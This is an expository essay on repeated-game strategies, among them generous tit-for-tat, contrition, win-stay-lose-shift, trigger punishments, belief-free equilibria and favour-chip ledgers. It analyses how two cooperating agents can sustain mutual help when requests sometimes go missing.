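Generous tit-for-tat forgives an observed refusal with probability g. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) traces the idea to a 1985 paper by Molander, who proposed mixing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation. An agent using this strategy doesn't try to find out why a request went unanswered, but its occasional forgiveness gives every retaliation a chance of ending.

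To find how often two such agents help each other, let x again be the long-run share of requests that get help. A is willing to help if B helped in the last round, which has probability x, or if B didn't help and A forgives it, which has probability (1 − x)g. A must also see the request, so

x = q[x + (1 − x)g]

and therefore

x = qg / (1 − q(1 − g))

The next table gives the results for q = 0.9. The last column shows what an agent would earn by refusing every request from a partner that uses the rule.

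| Forgiveness (g) | Requests answered | Payoff per round, both using the rule | Payoff per round from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 1.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 2.92 | 1.35 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 3.51 | 3.60 |
| 1 | 90% | 3.60 | 4.50 |

Forgiving three silences in ten raises the share of answered requests from zero to 73%, and forgiving eight in ten adds only another 15 percentage points. Agents need to forgive less when the channel is better. At q = 0.99, they answer 91% of requests if they forgive one silence in ten.

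The last column rises much more steadily, and at g = 0.8 an agent earns more by always refusing than by following the rule. An agent that helps gives up 1 now in the hope of better treatment next round. If its partner forgives most refusals anyway, helping makes little difference to that treatment, and the agent gains less than it gives up.

The classical upper limit on g makes this precise. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies* gives it as

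g = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P))

where T is the payoff from refusing a partner that helps, R is the payoff from mutual help, P is the payoff from mutual refusal and S is the payoff from helping a partner that refuses. In the helping game these are 5, 4, 0 and −1, and both expressions come to 0.8. The formula contains no error rate because theorists derived it for two-way errors in carrying out moves, in the limit where those errors become very rare.

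Missed requests lower the limit slightly. If B helps, the chance that A helps in the next round rises from qg to q, which is worth 5q(1 − g) to B. Helping reduces B's payoff by 1, which B recovers only if g is at most 1 − 1/(5q), or 0.78 when q = 0.9. If B also discounts the next round by δ = 0.9, the limit falls to 0.75. An asker that used the textbook value of 0.8 would therefore be slightly too generous, and a selfish colleague would do best to ignore all its requests.

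These limits assume that the colleague knows g and responds to it in its own interest. An asker confident of its colleagues' goodwill could forgive more, but it would then have no way to deter a colleague that turned out to be selfish.

### Tit-for-two-tats

Another way to stop a spiral is tit-for-two-tats, in which an agent refuses only after two silences in a row, so a single missed request does not lead to a refusal. If B misses two requests in a row, A refuses once, but B keeps helping after a single refusal, so A then helps again. At q = 0.9, two agents that use this rule answer about 89% of each other's requests. They can still get stuck in permanent refusal if both are silent for two rounds in a row, but this takes more than 2,000 rounds on average, compared with about 15 for tit-for-tat.

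Tit-for-two-tats is predictable enough for a partner to exploit. If B refuses every second request and tries to help with the others, it earns 3.60 a round, slightly more than the 3.56 it would earn by always trying to help. A's payoff falls from about 3.56 to 1.44. Au and Nau mention that in the second of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, tit-for-two-tats lost to a program called TESTER, which may defect on every other move.

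A strategy can take advantage of tit-for-two-tats without being designed to. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) gives a four-round cycle between tit-for-two-tats and win-stay-lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move if it did well and switches if it did badly. Over the cycle, tit-for-two-tats helps twice and gets help only once. With the payoffs of the helping game, tit-for-two-tats would earn 3 over the four rounds and win-stay-lose-shift would earn 9.

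### Contrition and knowing one's own mistakes

Contrite tit-for-tat is meant to distinguish an offence from a justified punishment. An agent using it loses good standing by failing to help a partner in good standing, and regains it by helping. The agent refuses to help only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

Suppose B fails to help in round 2 and knows it. In round 3, A refuses to help, and B helps to make amends. The punishment ends after that one round. In round 4, A helps because B has made amends, and B does not retaliate because it accepts that it deserved A's refusal.

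If B doesn't know that it missed a request, the repair fails. B believes it is in good standing, so it sees A's refusal in round 3 as an unprovoked offence. B refuses in round 4, and A, which thinks B has already been punished, treats this as a second offence. The agents make the same moves as two agents playing ordinary tit-for-tat.

Au and Nau make this objection to contrition in games where programs can't tell whether noise has affected their own moves. Their longer account, *Is it Accidental or Intentional* (2006), gives an example of how the players' histories can differ. One player tries to cooperate, but noise turns its move into a defection, and the other player defects on purpose. The first player's history records that it cooperated and the other defected, while the second player's history records that both defected.

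In the helping game, B could make amends because an empty inbox always means a missed request. But if requests come on only one day in five, as in the earlier example, and an agent apologises for every empty inbox, about 98% of its apologies will be for requests that were never sent. Language-model agents can also apologise in words, but they have no better reason to apologise for a request they don't know about.

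Yi and colleagues propose another rule that depends on recognising one's own errors. They searched all 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds, looking for ones that restored cooperation with a copy of themselves, could take advantage of a partner that always cooperates, and could not be exploited repeatedly. Four strategies met these criteria, and only one of them also recovered when both players made a mistake at once. A player using this strategy follows tit-for-tat until it notices its own mistake. It then does the opposite of its partner's last move until both cooperate again or the partner has defected twice in a row while the player cooperated.

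If B mistakenly refuses, it refuses again in the next round because A has just helped. A retaliates for two rounds, B helps in the second of them, and both help in the round after that. In simulations against the 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, this rule took over virtually the whole population from 99.3% of the starting points. But B has to know about its mistake to start the recovery. Yi and colleagues also rely on accidental cooperation to get two players out of mutual defection, and missed requests can't produce it.

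### Win-stay-lose-shift

Win-stay-lose-shift, also called Pavlov, does not require anyone to recognise a mistake. In the helping game, an agent using it repeats its last action after a good payoff (4 or 5) and switches after a bad one (0 or −1). Suppose A and B both use it, and B misses a request in round 2 but knows that it gave no help. A earned −1, so it switches to refusing. B earned 5, so it withholds help again, this time deliberately. Both earn 0 in round 3, so both switch and help in round 4.

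If B thinks that it was still helping in round 2, recovery takes one round longer. B tries to help again in round 3, but A refuses, so B switches to refusing. Both refuse in round 4, earn 0, and return to helping in round 5. Mutual refusal can't become permanent in either case, because it makes both agents switch back to helping.

The table compares the rules at q = 0.9. In the first two columns of figures, each rule plays a copy of itself.

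| Rule | Requests answered if agents know their own misses | Requests answered if they don't | Payoff per round from always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.3 | 73% | 73% | 1.35 |
| Tit-for-two-tats (before any collapse) | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 83% | 0% | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 76% | 71% | about 2.3 |

Contrite tit-for-tat has excellent overall results when agents know when they have missed a request, but it is useless when they don't. The weakness of win-stay-lose-shift is that, in nearly half of all rounds, it helps a partner that always refuses, because each refusal prompts it to try helping again.

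The timing of requests also matters. In the testing case, the asker makes its request on one day and the colleague makes its own the next morning, so the agents take turns. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a game like this in which players can't observe their own errors. In that game, neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay-lose-shift recovers from a mistake when playing a copy of itself. A strategy called Forgiver does recover, within three rounds, by refusing once after a refusal and then returning to cooperation whatever the partner does.

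Zagorsky and colleagues simulated evolution among 26 simple strategies, with two-way errors in 5% of moves. When help was worth five times its cost, 93% of random starting populations settled into a cooperative mixture dominated by Forgiver. When help was worth only twice its cost, 33% did, and most of the other populations ended up with grim strategies that never forgive. But how well Forgiver works depends on the order of moves. If both agents ask at the same time, as in the helping game, one missed request makes two Forgivers alternate just as two tit-for-tat agents would.

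### What happened in noisy tournaments

Calculations that pair a rule with a copy of itself don't show how it performs against the variety of partners an agent may meet. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov among many strategies, using tournaments, simulated evolution and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov did not perform well across different opponents.

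The noise they studied consisted of errors in carrying out a choice, and contrition works well with such errors as long as players can see what they actually did. The result is good evidence for contrition when an agent's machine crashes during the tests, but weak evidence for it when the request never arrives. The case for generosity applies better to missed requests, since forgiving at random doesn't require either agent to know what went wrong.

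Even rare errors change the results of Axelrod's second tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran it with the surviving code of all 63 original entries. Without errors, tit-for-tat won 63% of 25,000 repetitions, and players cooperated 75% of the time on average. When 1% of moves were flipped, average cooperation fell to 65% and tit-for-tat no longer came first.

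One entry that overtook it, by Otto Borufsen, behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. It also checks its opponent's record every 25 moves and stops cooperating if the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative. The program came third in Axelrod's original tournament, where spirals were less of a problem, and tenth in the noisy one.

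The winner of the noisy tournament cooperated 61% of the time, less than the average player and less than tit-for-tat's 70%. Knight and colleagues find that players did better under noise if they cooperated slightly less than their opponents. This is compatible with Wu and Axelrod's results, because a player can forgive reliable partners while giving up early on bad ones, and its overall cooperation rate doesn't show how it treats each kind. Knight and colleagues also point out that the comparison is a little unfair, as many of the original entrants would have included error correction if they had known about the noise.

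### Treating one anomaly as noise

The rules so far respond to a partner's latest moves and ignore its longer record. If a colleague has answered fifty requests in a row, its first silence seems much more likely to be an accident than a silence from a colleague with a mixed record. Au and Nau built this reasoning into a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS).

Au and Nau motivate their work with a story about the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing on their parapets during an informal peace when a salvo landed. A German soldier climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. They argue that the British found the apology convincing because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour.

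DBS builds a model of its partner that predicts the partner's next move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round: both cooperated, both defected, only DBS cooperated, or only the partner cooperated. At first DBS assumes that the partner plays tit-for-tat. When the partner has responded to the same outcome in the same way several times in succession, DBS adopts that response as a firm rule. It then looks ahead and chooses the moves that should earn it the most if the model is right.

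If the partner breaks a firm rule, DBS keeps the rule and acts as if the violation had not happened, but it starts counting violations. A later move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count passes a threshold, DBS infers that the partner's behavior has changed. It then treats its old rules as provisional, learns new ones from the partner's recent moves, and discards the old rules if they keep failing. Au and Nau call this procedure symbolic noise detection.

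The threshold has to allow for accidents in quick succession. With 10% noise over 200 rounds, Au and Nau calculate an 84% chance that errors will affect two consecutive moves at some point and a 16% chance that they will affect three. The best version of DBS used a threshold of 4.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a noise level of 10%. Seven finished in the top ten. The best, DBSz, came third with an average score of 408.0, while tit-for-two-tats came 30th with 388.4 and tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The two programs ahead of DBSz each had a team of 19 other entries that gave up points to raise its score. According to Au and Nau, DBS would have come first if the rules had limited these teams to ten programs.

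DBSz may have done well because it kept cooperation going about as well as tit-for-two-tats while wasting less help on defectors. Against opponents from outside those teams, it reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat and 55% for tit-for-two-tats. It cooperated with a defecting opponent in only 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two.

An asker could apply the same method to silence. If a reliable colleague goes quiet once, the asker would keep helping and see whether the silence persists. In the helping game, the asker loses at most 1 in payoff for each extra round of patience with a colleague that has turned hostile, but about 3.6 in every later round after losing a willing colleague. The asker therefore risks little by being patient, as long as it eventually stops.

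DBS has three weaknesses in this setting. Au and Nau acknowledge that it can't distinguish noise from occasional deliberate defections by a "hypocrite" that otherwise plays tit-for-tat. It also depends on partners behaving predictably. Most tournament programs do, but language models may not. Finally, if a channel broke, DBS would treat the lasting silence as a change in the partner's behaviour.

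### How people respond to noisy partners

People playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money often give each other the benefit of the doubt. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play games in which the computer sometimes reversed their choices. They distinguish leniency, which means not retaliating for a first defection, from forgiveness, which means returning to cooperation after a punishment. People cooperated much more in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The successful strategies in those games were lenient, and many were also forgiving.

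*It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), a follow-up, gives detailed figures for two of the original conditions. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, and each choice had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Players saw what their partner had done but not what their partner had intended. Help was worth either 1.5 or 4 times as much to the recipient as it cost the helper.

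When help was worth four times its cost, the 90 players in that condition cooperated in 59% of rounds. When a partner defected for the first time after unbroken cooperation, players still cooperated 66% of the time. The researchers estimated that 20% of players used tit-for-two-tats, 7% used ordinary tit-for-tat, and 23% always defected. Against this mix of players, tit-for-two-tats would have earned an average of 29.6 points per game, tit-for-tat 29.0, and always defecting 21.0. Leniency therefore brought little advantage over prompt retaliation.

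When help was worth only 1.5 times its cost, 72 players cooperated in 32% of rounds and tolerated a first defection 29% of the time. Always defecting was the best strategy against the others in that setting. Leniency makes sense only if the relationship is valuable enough to protect, as it would be in the helping game, where help is worth five times its cost.

The main finding about leniency has some independent support. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the 2012 study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classifies it as successful.

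Rand and colleagues then tested what would happen if players could see their partners' intentions. In the new condition, 84 people played with the same error rate, but after each round they learned both what their partner had chosen and what the computer had carried out. A third condition had no errors. The table shows how often people cooperated in the last four games of each session.

| Value of help relative to cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
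|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to about the level it reached without errors. If a partner's intended move differed from the actual one, players responded to the intended move 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies. When intentions were visible, 74% to 81% of the cooperative strategies people used depended on at most the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues suggest that people needed to look further back when intentions were hidden to work out what their partners meant to do.

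Some players still cared about outcomes. When help was worth 1.5 times its cost, about 15% followed a strategy that counted accidental defections against a partner even though they could see the partner had meant to cooperate. When help was worth four times its cost, about 19% overlooked an attempted defection if the computer had turned it into cooperation. So a few people would probably punish a colleague for missing a request even if they knew it had never arrived, but most players in this experiment would not have.

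People are less patient when they have to guess what their partner did. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) carried out every choice as intended but added random amounts to the payoffs, so players had to infer their partner's move. Noise again reduced cooperation, but here people did not respond with leniency. They mostly played tit-for-tat without noise but turned to always defecting when it was added. Those who still responded to their partner's behaviour mostly used unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger.

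Evans and Sesmero suggest that players defected partly to avoid being exploited by a partner they couldn't monitor, and partly because they thought their own defections would go unnoticed. Like the players in the experiments on leniency, an agent whose request has gone unanswered knows for certain that it got no help. But it has to guess whether its colleague made any choice at all, so a colleague that wants to refuse can pass off its refusal as a missed request.

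## How much punishment weak evidence can support

An asker can't tell from a single silence whether a colleague missed the request or is only pretending to have missed it. But it can deter refusals by punishing silence enough that a colleague does better by helping. This also punishes willing colleagues when they miss a request. Game theorists have worked out how large the punishment has to be and when an asker can reduce it.

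### Price wars that nobody caused

Economists first studied the problem in cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that have agreed to hold back production to keep the market price high. Each firm can see the price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before resuming the agreement. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) point out that teams have a similar problem, because partners see a project's output but not each other's effort.

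A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If price wars are long enough and the trigger price is well chosen, the risk outweighs the gain and no firm cheats. Every price war is then due to weak demand, and the firms start it even though they can work out that nobody cheated.

Green and Porter explain why it is rational for firms to go back to competing when prices are low. If firms ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and the agreement would fall apart. Once the other firms are competing, a firm that keeps limiting its output only loses money.

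An asker following such a rule would withhold help after a silence even if it were certain that its colleague had been willing, so the punishment does not express a finding of guilt. Agents that can talk to each other may be tempted to skip the punishment, since both know that nobody refused and both would gain. A single waiver that neither had expected would do no harm, but if colleagues come to expect waivers, they can refuse without being punished.

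Green and Porter believe that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fits their model. In an example with figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. In the model, these price wars hold the cartel together, though an observer might think each time that it had collapsed.

### The cost of deterring refusals

A small change to the helping game makes the loss easy to calculate. In each round, exactly one of the two agents needs help, and each is equally likely to need it. An agent that needs no help and has an empty inbox can tell that it missed a request, so both agents know whenever a request goes unanswered. The asker still can't tell whether the other agent saw the request.

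Suppose both agents help whenever they see a request, but after each silence they permanently stop cooperating with probability φ. They decide using a random number that both can see, so they always stop together.

Let V be the average payoff per round that each agent expects, with later rounds discounted by δ. A request gets through with probability q and creates a gain of b − c, which the agents share equally in the long run. V is therefore

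V = (1 − δ) × q(b − c)/2 + δ[1 − (1 − q)φ]V

The first term is the current round. The second is the future, which the agents lose if a request goes missing and the random number then tells them to stop. Rearranging gives

V = q(b − c)/2 − (1 − q) × δφV/(1 − δ)

An agent that sees a request must also prefer helping to refusing. Helping costs c now, while refusing puts the future at risk with probability φ. The agent will help if

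δφV ≥ (1 − δ)c

Any punishment beyond what this requires is wasted, so the agents should choose the φ that makes the two sides equal. Then δφV/(1 − δ) is exactly c, and

V = q(b − c)/2 − (1 − q)c

The last term is the loss from deterrence. Each silence must carry an expected penalty of c, or agents would gain by refusing. That penalty also falls on the share 1 − q of requests that go unanswered even when both agents are willing. The table gives the results for b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.95.

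| Chance of seeing a request (q) | Payoff if no punishment were needed | Payoff with the smallest sufficient punishment (V) | Chance that a silence ends cooperation (φ) | Average rounds until cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 3% | 3,700 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3% | 320 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 11% | 19 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 26% | 6 |

At q = 0.9, deterrence lowers each agent's payoff by only 0.1 a round. Grim trigger, which ends cooperation after the first silence, would cut the payoff to 0.62.

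The agents can deter refusals by pausing help temporarily instead of ending cooperation permanently. At q = 0.9, pausing all help for one round after 62% of silences deters refusals as well as stopping permanently after 3% of them, and the agents lose the same amount either way. At q = 0.5, even a two-round pause after every silence is slightly too weak, so the agents need three-round pauses.

Poorer visibility calls for harsher punishment because it makes the relationship less valuable, so the threat of ending it is weaker. Fewer requests get help, and agents punish more innocent silences. They therefore have to end the relationship more often to impose the same expected penalty. The relationship's value, V, reaches zero when visibility, q, falls to 2c/(b + c), which is one third here. Below that point, no punishment can sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.95 the actual limit is about 0.35, because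 the probability of punishment, φ, can't exceed 1.

When the channel is less reliable, a silent colleague is less likely to have seen the request. The asker therefore has less reason to blame the colleague, yet has to punish silence more severely.

More patient agents can use a smaller φ, but they lose just as much, because the formula for V doesn't include δ. They need better evidence to reduce the loss.

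### Judging several silences together

An agent can get better evidence by waiting for more of it. The economist David Pearce gives the reasoning in a passage quoted by yyasuda (2010) in *Green Porter Model and APS1986*. He argues that it is usually more efficient to punish severely on only the most telling evidence than to punish a wider range of outcomes less severely, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well.

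*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) finds that when patient partners monitor each other imperfectly, getting reports of that evidence sooner always makes cooperation harder. If they can monitor each other perfectly, getting reports sooner has the same effect as being more patient.

Suppose every request arrives but one reply in ten gets lost, and the colleague can't tell which ones. Suppose also that the asker judges each round separately. Refusing raises the chance of silence from 10% to 100%, so a penalty of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each silence is enough to deter a refusal that saves the colleague 1. A willing colleague still receives that penalty in one round out of ten, which averages 0.11 a round.

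The asker could instead judge two rounds at a time and punish only if both replies are missing. This happens to a willing colleague 1% of the time, and refusing once raises the chance to 10%. The penalty has to rise to 1/0.09, or 11.1, but a willing colleague receives it only once in a hundred two-round blocks. A willing colleague's average penalty is now 0.056 a round, half of what it was.

Judging three rounds at a time would reduce the loss further but would need a penalty of 111. At δ = 0.95, the entire future relationship is worth only a little more than 30 to each agent, so the asker cannot impose a large enough punishment.

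The method also requires the colleague not to know whether its first reply arrived. If it knew the reply had arrived, it could safely refuse the second request. This is a serious problem with missed requests, because a colleague that has answered a request knows that it has passed the test. To get a second answer, the asker would have to impose an expected penalty of 1 for a single silence, and then waiting would save nothing.

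An asker can still gain by waiting if it tolerates some refusals. Suppose it reviews 10,000 requests at a time, with q = 0.9, and punishes a colleague that answered fewer than 8,900. A colleague that answers every request it sees will fail only about 4 reviews in 10,000. A selfish colleague could ignore about 100 requests and still pass, and the pair would lose help worth 0.04 per request. They lose 0.2 per request if the asker punishes individual silences. But in a review of only 100 requests, a similar safety margin would let the colleague ignore about ten, and the pair would lose 0.4 per request. Long reviews therefore suit agents that exchange many requests and care about the distant future.

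Tolerating some refusals can also make sense because colleagues sometimes have good reasons to refuse. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, study very patient players whose private circumstances change over time. An apparently uncooperative act may signal such a change, so the other player forgives it and adjusts. But players also count these acts and start a punishment phase if they count suspiciously many. Under such a rule, a colleague could put off the tests to stop a leak of customer data, but it would be punished if it claimed to have a leak every week.

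### When only one side knows about the silence

Green and Porter's firms can start and end a price war together because they all see the same price. Two agents often have no such shared signal. If requests come at irregular times, an empty inbox usually means that nobody has asked for anything, so when B misses a request from A, only A knows that a request went unanswered.

If A stops helping for a round, B treats this as an unprovoked offence, as it would under contrite tit-for-tat. If B follows the same rule, it starts its own pause in the next round, when A is ready to cooperate again.

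A may foresee this and decide not to punish at all. Since it believes that B follows the rule, it concludes that B missed the request and that B still expects to cooperate. In Green and Porter's model, a firm joins the price war partly because the others are about to start competing too. Here B is not about to stop helping, and a pause would only provoke it, so A does better not to punish the silence. But if A never punishes silence, B can refuse whenever it likes.

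Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, says these games are complex because the players lack common information. The problem is milder when players' signals nearly always agree. Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, show that players can then always coordinate if their behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals, because old disagreements about what happened eventually stop mattering. Sugaya (2012) explains that with more general private signals, players may not have even approximate common knowledge of what has happened. Learning algorithms can misread each other in the same way. In Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, only one of two pricing programs could observe demand, and the other treated its low prices as cheating.

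### Rules that don't depend on beliefs

*A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ely and Välimäki, 1999) avoids the problem by using strategies that are best responses whatever the other player has done and seen, so neither player has to guess what the other knows. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) develops the general theory of equilibria with this property, called belief-free equilibria.

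Generous tit-for-tat is a simple example. In the original helping game, where both agents ask for help in every round, B does better to refuse if A forgives too large a share of silences. With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, the limit is about 77%. If A forgives exactly that share, B does equally well by helping or refusing.

B then expects the same total payoff whether it helps or refuses, regardless of what has happened before, so it gains nothing by working out whether A missed a request or is punishing it. If B uses the same rule, A is in the same position, and neither can do better by changing its strategy. The two agents answer about 87% of each other's requests, close to the 90% they would answer if they always tried to help.

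Ely and Välimäki use randomised strategies to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma. If players are patient and their private signals are accurate enough, they can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Ely and his coauthors find that the prisoner's dilemma is apparently an exception, because belief-free equilibria are too limited to support such a result in most other games. They also describe how Matsushima extends the prisoner's dilemma result to very noisy signals by adding a review phase, provided the players' signals are independent.

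The weakness of these equilibria is that B does no better by helping than by refusing. Suppose A sets its forgiveness at 77% because it thinks B's discount factor is 0.95. If B's discount factor is really 0.9, B does better to refuse every request. If it is 0.99, B does better to help every time, even when the rule requires it to refuse in response to a silence. A can then stop helping without being punished.

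Two results suggest that this problem is general. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable, because small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers strategies that remain optimal for every sufficiently high discount factor, so players don't need to know exactly how patient the others are. If players' private signals are independent given their actions, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma has both players refusing in every round.

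Sugaya proves a much broader folk theorem for private monitoring, which settled a question that Kandori had called one of the best known in economic theory. The theorem covers any number of players if each has enough possible signals. But it shows only that suitable equilibria exist, so an asker would still need to find a rule that its colleagues could follow.

### Reporting what each agent saw

If agents can talk, one that observes a silence privately can report it to the others. *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) study this approach. In their models, as Aoyagi (2005) describes them, players publicly report their private signals at the same time and can then base their behaviour on the reports.

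Suppose A reports that B didn't answer its request in round 7. If B missed the request, B learns this from the report, and both agents can start and end a pause together. B could also make amends, so contrite tit-for-tat would work as it does when agents know about their own misses.

The difficulty is getting A to report honestly. A pause hurts A as well as B, so A would rather not report B's silence, and B could then refuse to help without being punished. But if the penalty benefits A, A has a reason to report silences that didn't happen.

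A penalty that leaves A's payoff unchanged removes both temptations. For example, A could skip one of B's requests, which raises A's payoff by 1 and lowers B's by 5. In return, B could skip one of A's requests with probability 1/5, which on average lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 0.2. Reporting a silence then leaves A's payoff unchanged and lowers B's by 4.8. These figures leave out the chance that the skipped requests would have gone missing anyway. B can deduce that A has no reason to lie, although A has no strong reason to report the truth either.

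A third agent makes such penalties easier to design, because B can be made to help the third agent, which lowers B's payoff without changing A's. Compte proves a version of the folk theorem for three or more players and shows that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

Compte also finds that players may reduce the losses from deterrence by delaying their reports. This resembles the earlier example in which the asker judged two rounds together. If the asker waits until the end of a block of rounds to report which replies arrived, the colleague can't relax after a success. With missed requests, though, the colleague already knows when it has helped, so delay is less useful.

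All of this assumes the reports arrive. If A sends its report to the same queue that lost the request, B may miss the report too.

### Punishments that look like offences

Even if A and B understand each other, other agents may not understand them. Suppose A ignores a request from B because B ignored one earlier. A colleague that doesn't know about the earlier silence sees only that A failed to help.

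Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, study when punishment can work in networks where neighbours exchange useful messages but the connections keep changing. An agent can save effort by sending nothing. Its victim may never meet it again, so the victim passes on an accusation, and a later neighbour carries out the punishment. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that this can work only if, within a limited time, the offender always meets somebody who has heard the accusation. Otherwise the offender can hide what it did or delay the punishment until it hardly matters.

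In the main example of misreading, agent 1 sends nothing to agent 2. Under the rules, agents 1 and 4 should then send each other nothing when they meet, to punish agent 1. But agent 1 doesn't know whether agent 2's accusation went to agent 3 or agent 4. If it went to agent 3, then agent 4 and its neighbour agent 5 don't know about the first offence. When agent 1 accepts its punishment by sending nothing to agent 4, agents 4 and 5 see a new offence and have to punish agent 1 again. Agent 1 does better to cooperate with agent 4 and hide what it did to agent 2, so it has no reason to follow the rules.

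Vilaça and Rodrigues therefore focus on what they call safe protocols, in which agents never punish by staying silent. A punisher might instead send a useless message the same size as the useful one. In another version, the offender must use resources to send "penance" messages before it receives anything of value, and it must use more resources as the number of accusations against it rises.

This model assumes that messages always arrive, so silence is always deliberate. When requests can go missing, silence is even harder for a bystander to interpret, because it could be an offence, a punishment or an accident. An asker that decides to withhold help should therefore reply with an explicit refusal that identifies the request it is responding to. B then learns from the reply that it missed something, and A can show the reply to any colleague that asks why it didn't help.

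## Crediting help instead of punishing silence

An agent that punishes silence will sometimes punish another agent that never saw the request. Two agents can avoid this by recording the help they give each other and ignoring unanswered requests. Each act of help earns the helper some help later, and an agent that never helps eventually stops getting help.

### Hidden chances to help

Economists study such arrangements with a model that Möbius introduced in 2001. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) uses a two-player version. In each period, each player has probability p of receiving a dollar, and they never both receive one. A player with a dollar can keep it or send some or all of it to the other, and on average money grows in value when sent. Both players see any transfer, but a player who has no dollar and is sent nothing can't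 tell whether its partner kept a dollar or never had one. Kalla (2010) explains in *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions* that an agreement to share every dollar therefore fails, because either player could keep its money unnoticed.

The model applies to missed requests if receiving a dollar stands for seeing a request. In the version of the helping game where exactly one of the two agents needs help each round, each agent has a 45% chance of seeing a request from the other when q = 0.9. In the remaining 10% of rounds, the request goes missing. These rounds are the model's quiet periods, when neither player has a chance to help.

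The main difference is that a player in the model always knows whether it could have helped, but a colleague that misses a request may not. The model therefore describes the temptation of a colleague that saw the request and could pretend it hadn't. A colleague that really missed it behaves like a player with no dollar.

### Keeping count with chips

Möbius's solution was a system of chips. *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) analyses a version in which each player starts with the same number of chips, such as two. A player that does a favour gets a chip from the player it helped, and a player without chips gets no favours until it has done one. The chips can be entries in a ledger.

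| Round | What happens | A's chips | B's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks, B helps | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | A asks, B misses the request | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | A asks, B helps | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | A asks, B sees the request but doesn't help | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | B asks, A helps | 1 | 3 |

The silence in round 2 leaves the ledger unchanged whether B missed the request or ignored it, so nobody has to interpret it. Either way, B doesn't earn the chip it could have earned by helping. If B never helped, it could get only two favours before running out of chips, and A would lose a total of 2 by granting them. The refusal in round 4 doesn't start a retaliation spiral, because both agents know that A has no chips. B also has a reason to check its inbox, since it can earn chips only from requests it sees.

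An agent can still refuse to honour a chip. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies a game with a similar weakness. Players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but a player may break its promise on purpose or because it has run out of what it needs to pay. In the chip scheme, an agent's only reason to help is that it wants the next chip.

The refusal in round 4 wastes a gain of 4. Olszewski and Safronov show that, in the long run, every possible division of the chips is equally common. If each agent starts with n chips, there are 2n + 1 divisions, and in two of them one agent has no chips and its requests are turned down. Agents therefore turn down 1 in 2n + 1 of the requests they see, which is one in five with two chips each and one in 21 with ten.

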